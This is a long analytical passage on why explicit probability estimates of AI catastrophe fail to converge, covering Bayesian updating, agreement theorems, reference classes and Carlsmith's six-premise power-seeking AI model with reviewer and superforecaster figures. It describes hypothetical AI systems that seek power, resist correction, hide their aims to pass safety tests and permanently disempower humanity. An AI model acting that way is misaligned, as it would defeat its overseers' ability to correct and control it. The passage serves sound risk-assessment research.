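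Letting people design their own breakdowns would avoid this. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) found in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* that they could train people to construct complete and useful breakdowns for checking a numerical estimate. But assessors with different breakdowns can't compare their inputs line by line, which is much of the reason for sharing a method. A reasonable compromise would be to let assessors use their own breakdowns first, then translate the results into the common steps and flag the steps that fit badly.

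### Seeing an assumption and correcting it

Karger starts his case for explicit probabilities by observing that people already rely on forecasts without stating them. A congressional hearing on AI risk makes sense only if the risk is large enough to matter for policy, but the participants rarely say how large they think it is. Karger wants a public set of reference probabilities from experts and from people with a record of accurate forecasts. Someone who disagrees can then say they are much more or much less worried than the forecasters and explain what the forecasters missed. He thinks that without this reference set, people find it much harder to discuss their disagreements in such a complicated policy debate.

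He would like to track beliefs about catastrophic risks over time, and beliefs about which policies would reduce them, much as economists track expectations about the economy. Economists have regularly surveyed professional forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s, and central banks follow the results.

An older example shows the harm vagueness can do. In 1961 military advisers told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The phrase came from General David Gray, who had meant about 30%. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Gray came to believe that his imprecise wording had contributed to the blunder, which numbers might have prevented. A stated probability at least lets readers question why it is 30% and not 60%.

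But a visible mistake can go uncorrected for a long time. The 1975 decomposition study included a question about how many cards with the words "Carefree Sugarless Gum" people had sent to a Philadelphia radio station. The published answer was 66.5 billion, or about 16 cards for every person then alive, when the correct number was 66.5 million. Almost twenty years later, MacGregor and Armstrong reported that other papers had cited the wrong figure without anybody questioning it.

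Stating a wrong assumption can even do harm. In the 1989 training study, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that misinformation about a fact used in a breakdown could seriously bias estimates. A false number in an official model might do more damage than one assessor's private false belief, because everyone who uses the model relies on that number.

Defenders can fairly answer that the gum figure could be corrected only because it was in print. If the study had given only "an enormous number of cards", there would have been no error to find. They can also point to a large effort to test numerical judgments. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, supported five university teams in four geopolitical forecasting tournaments to find the best ways to elicit and combine people's forecasts.

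Both answers depend on having something to check the number against. The radio station had a true count, and geopolitical forecasters learn within months or years whether the event happened. Inflation forecasters get a new official figure every month. An assessor who gives a 50% chance that people will fail to contain a superhuman AI has no comparable feedback. Readers of an AI risk model can check its arithmetic, definitions and historical data, such as past losses from cybercrime, but the containment estimate, though visible, may go uncorrected indefinitely.

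Karger says that the experts and the forecasters might both be wrong, that forecasting is only one of several approaches, and that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very improbable events. He also thinks policymakers have trouble relying on a "black box number" from strangers. His example of a useful forecast is a short-run index of retail sales that he helps produce, which informs discussions at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Its producers can state exactly how they build it from data they understand.

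He also defends a weaker claim than the four-premise argument requires. A reference set of probabilities would help a debate even if nobody changed their mind, because people would know where they stood relative to each other. That is a good reason to publish explicit estimates, but it gives us no reason to expect them to converge.

### From corrected inputs to closer estimates

In the earlier example of the three-step model, one government entered 0.8 and the other 0.2 for the first step, the chance that someone builds a system far more capable than people within ten years. A careful new study of AI progress might put this chance at 0.6.

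If both governments adopt that value, the first government's estimate falls from 20% to 15% and the second's rises from 0.02% to 0.06%, so the ratio between them drops from 1,000 to 250. If the second government objects that the study measured the wrong abilities and keeps its own value of 0.2, the ratio drops only to 750.

A correction that only one side accepts can also push the estimates apart. If the study had found 0.9 and only the first government had adopted it, that government's estimate would have risen to 22.5% while the other stayed at 0.02%, and the ratio between them would have grown to 1,125.

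Premise 4 therefore needs the further assumption that people will accept the same correction. This is often safe. Two competent teams will agree that one of them multiplied wrongly, and both will look up the population of the United States in the same kind of source. The assumption is much less safe when the correction requires judgment, because an assessor's prior affects which evidence they find relevant and how much weight they give it.

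People who accept a correction to one step may still not accept what it does to the total. MacGregor and Armstrong describe a 1991 study by MacGregor and Lichtenstein in which people estimated the same quantity by different methods and then had to reconcile the results. They tended to settle somewhere between the two numbers. Suppose both governments accept 0.6 for the first step but still give some weight to their old totals, so each takes the geometric mean of its old and new totals. The first government ends at about 17% and the second at about 0.035%, a ratio of 500. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between them narrows only half as much as it would have if both had adopted their new totals.

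An assessor who settles on an estimate between the model's result and their own overall judgment isn't necessarily being irrational. If they find the result unbelievable, the model may well be wrong, and a strong overall judgment is some evidence of that. But this lets an assessor agree with every change to the inputs and still not move their estimate very far. An assessor could also lower another input until the product returned to the old total, which would restore the original disagreement even though the inputs had been revised.

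Supporters might answer that people would stop resisting once they had spent enough time on each other's arguments. Karger had hoped for something similar. But when his institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, he saw "very little convergence", even though he estimates that each person did 50 to 100 hours of work.

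## The objection that contested priors dominate

In that project, the sceptical participants' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried participants' was 20%. The two groups barely changed their estimates, which doesn't surprise critics of a shared method. They think each group's estimate comes mostly from its prior, and that writing down assumptions doesn't change the prior.

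### Why shared evidence can preserve a gap

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% gives it odds of about 1 to 832, while someone who puts it at 20% gives it odds of 1 to 4, which are about 208 times as high.

Suppose they both agree that an alarming experiment has a Bayes factor of 100. The sceptic's estimate rises to about 10.7% and the worried person's to about 96.2%. Their odds are now about 1 to 8.3 and 25 to 1, which still differ by a factor of 208. The ratio stays the same because the shared Bayes factor multiplies both people's odds, as it did for the two governments earlier.

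The other measures of disagreement do change, but in opposite directions. The ratio of the two probabilities falls from 167 to 9, while the gap between them grows from 20 to 85 percentage points. Both changes come from converting odds back into probabilities.

Evidence can still be useful despite the cancellation. The two people started on opposite sides of a 1% limit, and the experiment put both above it. Equally strong reassuring evidence would have put both below it, at about 0.0012% and 0.25%. So besides pointing to the difference in priors, the critics need to claim that the evidence about AI catastrophe is weak or that people can't agree on how to read it.

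### What years without a catastrophe settle

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, and it seems natural to count each quiet year as evidence. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is unknown but the same every year. An assessor can describe their prior for that chance with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, a and b, work like imaginary counts of catastrophic and quiet years. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on learning from shared data, gives the updating rule: after n years with no catastrophe, the estimated chance for the next year is a/(a + b + n).

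| Prior | Before any data | After ten quiet years | After ten years with one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1% | 0.09% | 9.2% |

The first prior is uniform, so it gives every yearly chance equal weight. The second puts extra weight near 0 and 1, and the third puts nearly all its weight close to 0.

Ten years without a catastrophe lower all three estimates, but the highest is then about 92 times the lowest. The odds under the first and third priors differ by a factor of exactly 100 before and after those ten years. They would still differ by that factor after a century without a catastrophe, when the estimates would be about 1% and 0.01%. A single catastrophe would do the most to settle the disagreement, bringing the first and third estimates within a factor of two of each other, but if it were extinction,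 nobody would be left to observe it.

A record without a catastrophe is evidence against high estimates. If the yearly chance were 50%, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,000. But the record provides almost no evidence for choosing among low estimates, because a decade without a catastrophe is 99% likely if the yearly chance is 0.1% and 99.999% likely if it is one in a million.

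Even this calculation gives the record too much weight, because it assumes the chance of catastrophe is the same every year. The AI systems of ten years ago could hardly have caused a catastrophe under anyone's theory, so a worried assessor can fairly say that most of the years without one shouldn't count.

### When rational people have to agree

Two theorems seem to imply that reasonable people will end up agreeing. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the first in 1962, for two people with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the theorem's condition as agreement on what events are possible. The two people's probabilities can differ by any amount, as long as neither person gives zero to something the other considers possible.

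Under that condition, both are certain that their forecasts will merge. Blackwell and Dubins showed that as the data accumulate, the largest difference between their probabilities for any statement about the future shrinks to zero.

The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes, though. QuantEcon simulates two people who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially expects heads on 11% of tosses and the other on 89%. (Strictly, a related theorem guarantees agreement for a coin with a fixed bias.) After 600 tosses, their forecasts of the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but their probabilities for some statement about the coin's long-run behaviour still differ by 23 points. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no observed cases to learn from.

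The second theorem doesn't need a long record. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that two people with the same prior must have equal updated probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge, even if the two have different information. Common knowledge means that both people know the two figures, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people with a uniform prior each make one private toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. If they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they have to exchange revised figures repeatedly, but the theorem implies they will end up with the same figure.

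This seems to support a shared method. Aumann mentioned Delphi as a practical way of reaching agreement and suggested that his theorem might provide a theoretical foundation for reconciling people's probabilities. But he wrote that reconciliation makes sense if people are implicitly exchanging information, "but not if we are talking about 'innate' differences in priors."

The critics allege a difference in priors, but Aumann's theorem assumes that there is none. Aumann traces this assumption to the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four more assumptions that the proof needs but the theorem's usual wording leaves unstated, such as that it is common knowledge between the two people that each of them updates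 by the standard rule.

The worried and sceptical groups had heard each other's estimates and kept disagreeing, so at least one of these assumptions failed, though not necessarily the one about priors. Aumann pointed out that people who respect each other's abilities may still suspect each other of systematic bias, which gives them a reason not to change their estimates. We can't tell from the estimates alone whether the groups had different priors or distrusted each other's reasoning. A shared method could reduce distrust by letting each side inspect the other's steps, but it offers no obvious way to resolve a difference in priors.

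### Reading the same evidence differently

Both theorems leave out a common kind of disagreement, in which people draw different conclusions from the same result. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, give the example of a study finding that peers strongly influence people. An economist who already thinks such effects are small is more likely to decide that the data or methods are unreliable.

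Acemoglu and colleagues show that this can keep people disagreeing forever, even with unlimited shared data. Their model is abstract, but we can apply it to safety tests of AI systems. Suppose one assessor starts with a probability of 2/3 that advanced AI is dangerous, and another starts with 1/3. Every test ends in an alarm or an all-clear.

The first assessor expects alarms in 70% of tests if AI is dangerous and 30% if it's safe. The second expects 80% and 20%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the tests have nothing to do with danger, in which case any frequency of alarms is possible.

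If the long-run frequency turns out to be 70%, the first assessor becomes almost certain that AI is dangerous. The second leans the same way for a while, since 70% is much closer to 80% than to 20%. But as results accumulate, chance can no longer explain the shortfall from 80%, so the second assessor concludes that the tests are uninformative and goes back to 1/3.

Both assessors now expect an alarm in 70% of future tests, but they still disagree about the danger. If the frequency had been 75%, both would have dismissed the tests and returned to their starting estimates of 2/3 and 1/3. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, with these priors, the gap in this kind of model never ends up smaller than 1/3, whatever the frequency. This holds even though each assessor began almost certain that they themselves would learn the truth from the tests.

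The result shows only that agreement can fail. Whether it does depends on how quickly an assessor's probability falls off for frequencies they did not expect. In one standard version of the model, agreement survives if the probability falls off as fast as a bell curve, but can break down if it does so more slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the initial doubt is small enough, the two people's beliefs stay close for long periods before diverging. A policy may need agreement only for that long.

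With finite evidence, people who learn the same facts can even move their probabilities in opposite directions. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, describes two polling experts before an election with two parties and four candidates. One expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the other gives it 7/12. They then learn who won each party's primary. The first expert had thought the first party's nominee was its weaker candidate, while the second had thought she was the strongest candidate in the race. So the first expert lowers the party's chance to 1/3 and the second raises it to 2/3, and neither has made a mistake.

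This kind of polarisation happens exactly when one person's Bayes factor for the evidence is above 1 and the other's is below it. Suppose, for example, that a powerful new AI system passes every safety test. The sceptic thinks safe systems are more likely to pass and uses a Bayes factor of 1/2 for catastrophe. The worried assessor thinks perfect results are more typical of a system that can hide its aims and uses a factor of 2. The sceptic's estimate falls from 0.12% to 0.06%, the worried assessor's rises from 20% to 33%, and the ratio of their odds grows from 208 to 832.

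A shared method could prescribe one Bayes factor for a clean test, but that factor would be a convention. Assessors would then disagree about the convention, and each would have a good reason to object.

### Where priors for AI catastrophe come from

Critics argue that people assessing AI risk have no record of outcomes to learn from, no agreed set of similar cases and no tested theory of how very capable AI systems behave. Assessors therefore choose their inputs based on their general outlook on technology, institutions and human affairs, they say, and people with different outlooks choose different inputs.

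The estimates are consistent with this. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal cites a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. titotal explains part of the range by comparing the question with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who has no idea of the answer still knows that it is below the populations of the largest countries and well above that of Vatican City. A very small probability has no such lower bound, so a wrong estimate can be off by almost any factor.

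One remedy is to base the prior on history. A *reference class* is a set of past cases that an assessor treats as similar to the current one. A car insurer might use all the drivers in a customer's city. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds people at nearly all kinds of mental work. The table shows what five of them imply about the risk of disaster over fifty years.

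| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
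| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is over 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff's prior for AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes. One person produced that range from one set of data, and it is wider than the gap between the two groups' medians, although those medians concern a later date and a broader kind of catastrophe.

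There are reasonable arguments for and against each reference class. Most arguments for AI risk appeal to the power of intelligence, which favours the comparison with humans and other animals. But biological extinctions may have different causes from an AI catastrophe. Comparing AI with other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovas, makes sense if alleged threats are the natural category, but less sense if an AI with its own goals is more dangerous than threats without goals.

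The invention class also has the zero-event problem. Freitas-Groff uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior for it and acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice, since no invention has yet caused human extinction. With that prior, 81 inventions without an extinction give 0.61%, the lowest figure in the range. With a Beta(0.01, 1) prior, the same 81 inventions would give about 0.012%, one-fiftieth as much. So assessors who agree on the reference class can still disagree about the prior.

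Freitas-Groff acknowledges the complaint that this kind of forecasting ends in "reference-class tennis", with each side answering the other's comparison with one it prefers. He finds the complaint informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and because the exercise shows which class a high or low estimate depends on. In his data, the more people trust the comparison with humans' effect on other species, the more they should worry. That is useful to know, but it is relocation in the sense defined earlier, because the disagreement about the final estimate has become one about whether AI is more like a new species or a new product.

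Freitas-Groff's results count somewhat against the highest estimates. Most of the classes in his table don't support a probability of extinction above 50%. Someone whose estimate is 90% needs an argument for why AI is worse than nearly everything in the table. Such arguments exist, but that person can't claim that history alone supports the estimate. Freitas-Groff describes his work as rough and says he wouldn't treat his priors as the final word.

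### The case against using the estimates at all

The best-known version of the objection comes from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They start from the principle that a state restricting people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. A forecaster who wants to influence policy must therefore be able to convince a sceptic, and they think there are only three known ways to do so.

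An inductive estimate relies on past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a reference class is never perfectly clear, even for car insurance, where they suggest the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%. Comparable cases are harder to find for political events, and harder still for human extinction caused by AI. They dismiss comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution because these give no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

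A deductive estimate relies on a trusted model of how the world works. Asteroid risk is unusual in having one. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how their frequency depends on size, so they can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much energy would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, the unknowns concern technology and governance, and nobody has a comparable model.

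Good data is also of limited use without a good theory. titotal takes a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear mathematical pattern, and extends the pattern to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism causes extinction in the next 50 years. But the data support the pattern over only about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the line on the graph curved down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

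That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the 2022 tournament that Karger's institute ran. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph. Participants' written explanations contained few quantitative models, especially for what would happen after powerful AI existed.

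Forecasters usually answer such doubts by pointing to their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a track record can't show whether someone overestimates very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but rounds anything below 1% up to 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, with every probability equally common, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the first to reliably score better under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

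Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people with high estimates are more likely to take up forecasting, and they think there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind afterwards. They predict that forecasters who know the medians from an earlier tournament may start from those and adjust only slightly, so the range of estimates could narrow without anybody learning anything. This is the conformity problem again, and it would make the shared method look successful.

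### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The argument about track records goes too far. It shows that overall scores are a poor way to detect inflated estimates of rare events, but a much more direct test exists. If a forecaster accurately gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is only 5%. Enough questions about rare events would therefore soon expose a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that success on these questions is little evidence that a forecaster is right about AI extinction, and they seem right about that.

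They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates, because forecasters with a range of possible values will report the mean. A person who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally plausible would report about 0.5%. That isn't an error, though, because 0.5% is that person's probability for the event and the figure at which they would expect to break even over many bets of this kind.

Defenders of forecasting add that leaving out the number doesn't avoid the judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, which they expect would increase existential risk. That is a claim about how a probability would change, and they can't defend it without some view of the probability. They do recommend policies that work across a range of estimates and are "helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader commented under the essay that governments should also check whether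 the policies help if the risk is high.

Other serious risks lack a clean reference class too. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, but governments still have to judge whether a crisis might turn nuclear. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the AI estimates are too poorly grounded to justify costly rules, though they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events. The disagreement is therefore partly about political philosophy, because someone who thinks governments should act on their best guess won't accept that the guess must first convince every reasonable sceptic.

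One reply is that people with different outlooks often expect different things to happen before any catastrophe, so they can learn from earlier warning events. Suppose a worried assessor gives an 80% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid for a day, and a sceptic gives it 1%. Both think that if a catastrophe is coming, there's a 90% chance that such an attack will happen first.

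| | Worried assessor | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| If the attack happens | 22.5% | 10.8% | 2 |
| If it never happens | 10% | 0.012% | 825 |

The attack would nearly end the disagreement. The worried assessor already expected it, so its Bayes factor is only about 1.2 for them, compared with about 100 for the sceptic. Despite the cancellation at the start, shared evidence can narrow a spread, but only if people agree on what they saw and have different Bayes factors for it.

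If the attack never happens, the ratio between the two estimates grows much larger, as it did with the quiet years, because the worried assessor halves their estimate while the sceptic divides theirs by ten. A method that collects warning signs would therefore narrow disagreement mainly if the signs were bad. The example also depends on the 90% that both accept. If the sceptic thought grid attacks were unrelated to the kind of catastrophe in question, the attack would have a Bayes factor of 1 for them, and they would stay at 0.12%.

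### Which steps depend on priors

The objection is usually about the whole estimate, but some parts of an estimate are better understood than others. In the three-step chain used earlier, someone builds a system far more capable than people, the system pursues unintended aims, and people fail to contain it.

The first step is partly a question about technological progress, where forecasts can be checked within months or years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting AI milestones is meaningful and that skill at it is evidence of future skill. Researchers can now also measure some of what bears on the second step by testing existing systems. "Dominated by priors" is therefore a poor description of these two inputs, or at least a much weaker criticism of them than of the third.

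People can dispute even the first step, because they have to agree on what would count. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters together put the probability at 96%. The question defined matching human intelligence as performance on graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought the definition so watered down that it meant little for policy. An assessor can accept every measurement and still deny that it measures the step in the model.

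The containment step lacks such feedback. An assessor can look at how people control present systems, but must then decide how far this carries over to future ones. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this situation, in which people can agree on every test result and still disagree about what the results mean.

How much this affects the final estimate depends on which steps the assessors disagree about. The two governments in the earlier example differed by factors of 4, 10 and 25 on the three steps. On a logarithmic scale, the first step accounts for a fifth of their disagreement and the last for almost half. If all the good evidence concerned the first step, their final estimates would still differ by a factor of 250 even if they agreed on that step completely. But if two other governments disagreed mainly about how fast AI will progress, the same evidence could remove most of their gap. The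 critics are right about AI in general only if assessors disagree most on the steps with the least evidence, and whether they do is an empirical question.

### How to criticise a prior

People can give reasons against a prior, and some of those reasons are good, so a disagreement about priors doesn't have to end the argument. Critics often write as if it does, treating a prior as a matter of taste.

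A prior can have consequences that the person who holds it doesn't believe. A uniform prior for the yearly chance of catastrophe seems to express ignorance, yet it implies a 91% chance of at least one catastrophe in the first ten years. Someone equally ignorant about the chance per decade would choose a uniform prior for that and get 50%. Both people claim to know nothing, but their numbers conflict, so at least one has assumed something without noticing.

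Assessors can also check how well a prior predicted what has already happened. The uniform prior gave the ten quiet years a probability of 9%, while Beta(0.01, 1) gave them 97%. If those years count as evidence at all, they favour the second prior by a modest factor of about 11.

Another way to test a prior is to apply the reasoning behind it to other cases. titotal imagines a man called Ed, who knows almost nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to go very low, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. If Ed gave 5% to a hundred unrelated disasters he knew nothing about, he would be predicting that about five of them would happen. People who give AI catastrophe at least a few per cent purely out of humility are making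 Ed's mistake, though people with specific arguments for those numbers aren't.

The origin of a belief can also count against it. If people with high estimates of the risk choose to work on AI safety and people with low estimates take other jobs, the field's average estimate will be high whether or not the risk is. Similarly, people whose work or investments give them a reason to think the risk is small may give low estimates even if it is large. This is a reason to give less weight to the number of people who hold a view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

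Philosophers have long disagreed about whether priors must do more than obey the laws of probability. Subjectivists think they need not, while objectivists think the evidence, or the lack of it, determines the right prior. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) defends a third approach, which evaluates priors by the beliefs they would lead to. On this view, a good prior is one that would converge to the truth as evidence comes in.

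That standard rules out giving AI catastrophe a probability of exactly zero, since no evidence could change that estimate. It does much less to distinguish between other priors. If the yearly chance is constant and data are unlimited, estimates starting from Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.01, 1) both converge to the true value, so both priors pass. Their estimates differ substantially only when data are scarce, as they are for AI assessors.

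These criticisms can rule out a probability of zero, a uniform prior that nobody believes, and a 5% that only means "I don't know". They also give some reason to doubt estimates near 90%. But they would not force a sceptic at 0.12% or a worried person at 20% to change their estimate, because each can offer a respectable historical comparison and specific arguments about AI.

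## Six premises filled in by different people

Comparing how different people fill in the same model is one way to check whether assessors disagree most on the steps with the least evidence. The best-documented example is a six-premise argument that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Its author, twelve reviewers and 21 superforecasters have assigned probabilities to the premises. These estimates date from 2021 to 2023 and may not match what the same people believe now.

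### Carlsmith's model

Joe Carlsmith set out the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith worries that they would tend to seek power whatever their objectives, because power helps with most objectives. If the objectives were faulty, the systems might then work against the people trying to correct them.

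His estimate is the product of six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. *Timelines.* By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build these systems (65%).
2. *Incentives.* People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. *Alignment difficulty.* It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
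4. *High-impact failures.* Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. *Disempowerment.* The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. *Catastrophe.* This outcome drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

These inputs rest on very different kinds of reasons. The 65% for timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend, and he invites readers to substitute their own. On incentives, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, but allows a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems will do the work instead. He finds alignment difficulty harder to judge. Building a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances looks very hard to him, but the premise covers only the circumstances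 the system would actually meet, and he expects ordinary testing to catch many problems before deployment.

His figure for high-impact failures is higher because accepting the earlier premises already means imagining dangerous systems that people are tempted to use. He has doubts partly because he expects smaller accidents to happen first, which would give people a chance to respond. On disempowerment, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the loss of all human control. He admits he hasn't thought very much about the last premise.

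The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. He calls the estimate unstable because it moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. When he tries low-end and high-end values for the premises, the result ranges from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but the revised report gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which inputs he changed.

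### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft and supply their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects twelve of these reviews, the last of which he added in 2023. The reviewers' overall estimates were 0.00002%, under 0.001%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 2%, 2%, 3.5%, 9%, 12%, 30%, 65% and over 77%. The highest is almost four million times the lowest.

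Two reviewers account for most of that ratio, which falls to about 190 without them. One is an anonymous computer scientist who may have misread a premise. The other is the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment, 400 and 80 times lower than Carlsmith's estimates. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted humanity could lose power permanently.

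The table gives the range of inputs from the ten reviewers who kept to Carlsmith's premises. It leaves out the computer scientist, who skipped one premise, and Nate Soares, who merged several. One of the ten gave no figure for the last premise.

| Premise | Range, ten reviewers | Ratio | Ratio without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10% to 90% | 9 | 9 |
| Incentives | 20% to 90% | 4.5 | 1.8 |
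| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% to 80% | 800 | 5.3 |
| High-impact failures | 10% to 95% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% to 95% | 190 | 4.8 |
| Catastrophe | 50% to 98% | 2 | 2 |

The critics' objection fits Thorstad's case well, because nearly all the difference between his estimate and the others' comes from premises about how very capable AI systems would behave. It fits the remaining nine people less well. They differed by a factor of nine on timelines, and evidence about timelines accumulates every year. If all nine had used the same value for timelines, the ratio between the highest and lowest products of their inputs would have dropped from 108 to 42, closing about a fifth of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

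However, agreement on timelines would have widened the gap between some reviewers' estimates. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both estimated the overall risk at 2%. Wallace gave timelines 10% and high-impact failures 95%, while the engineer gave them 90% and 10%, so their disagreements on these two premises nearly cancelled out. If both had adopted Carlsmith's 65% for timelines, Wallace's estimate would have risen to about 11% and the engineer's would have fallen to about 1.6%.

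The reviewers may also have been judging different claims. Carlsmith concedes that his premises are imprecise enough for two people to disagree about one while having different things in mind. In a later workshop on the model, participants found "advanced capability" too vague. They also complained that the alignment premise covers very different worlds, including one where careful developers have safe systems and reckless competitors don't. An assessor then has to judge the chance of a trillion-dollar failure across all of those worlds. Carlsmith thinks the overall probability of permanent disempowerment is less ambiguous than the premises, so some of the disagreement about inputs may come from people reading the premises differently.

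### The superforecasters' answers

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. They first answered alone, then moved to a platform where they could question each other's views and revise their own. Some other superforecasters apparently joined at that stage. The table uses the medians of everyone's latest forecasts as of May 2023. A log gap above zero means Carlsmith gave the higher probability.

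| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −0.16 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 0.41 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.90 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.21% | 25 | 1.39 |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. Their estimates for these three inputs multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his. But they were more optimistic about high-impact failures, which roughly offset their pessimism on the other three. The two sides therefore nearly agreed on the chance that power-seeking AI would do over a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which the superforecasters put at about 10% and Carlsmith at 14%.

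Their final estimates differ by a factor of 25, mostly because they disagree about what would happen after such a disaster. Carlsmith put the chance that humanity would then permanently lose power at 40%, while the superforecasters put it at 5%. This supports the critics, because nobody has observed an AI disaster on that scale or the recovery from one.

If the superforecasters had adopted Carlsmith's inputs for the better-understood premises (timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty), their product would have fallen to about 0.1%, and the ratio of his product to theirs would have grown from 25 to 49. Agreement on disempowerment alone would have cut the ratio to about 3.

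Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics, and one reason he gave for not deferring to the superforecasters was that forecasting skill has little bearing on it. Someone who thinks a future run by AI systems could still be good may reject the premise without disagreeing about anything that will happen. A shared method could limit the disagreement to events by estimating the chance of permanent disempowerment instead. The two figures would then be 5.4% and 0.5%, a ratio of about 10.

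The superforecasters also gave an overall probability that all six premises are true, and the median was 1%. That is about five times the product of their median inputs, so Carlsmith's estimate is about 25 times theirs if we multiply the inputs but only about 5 times theirs if we compare the overall answers.
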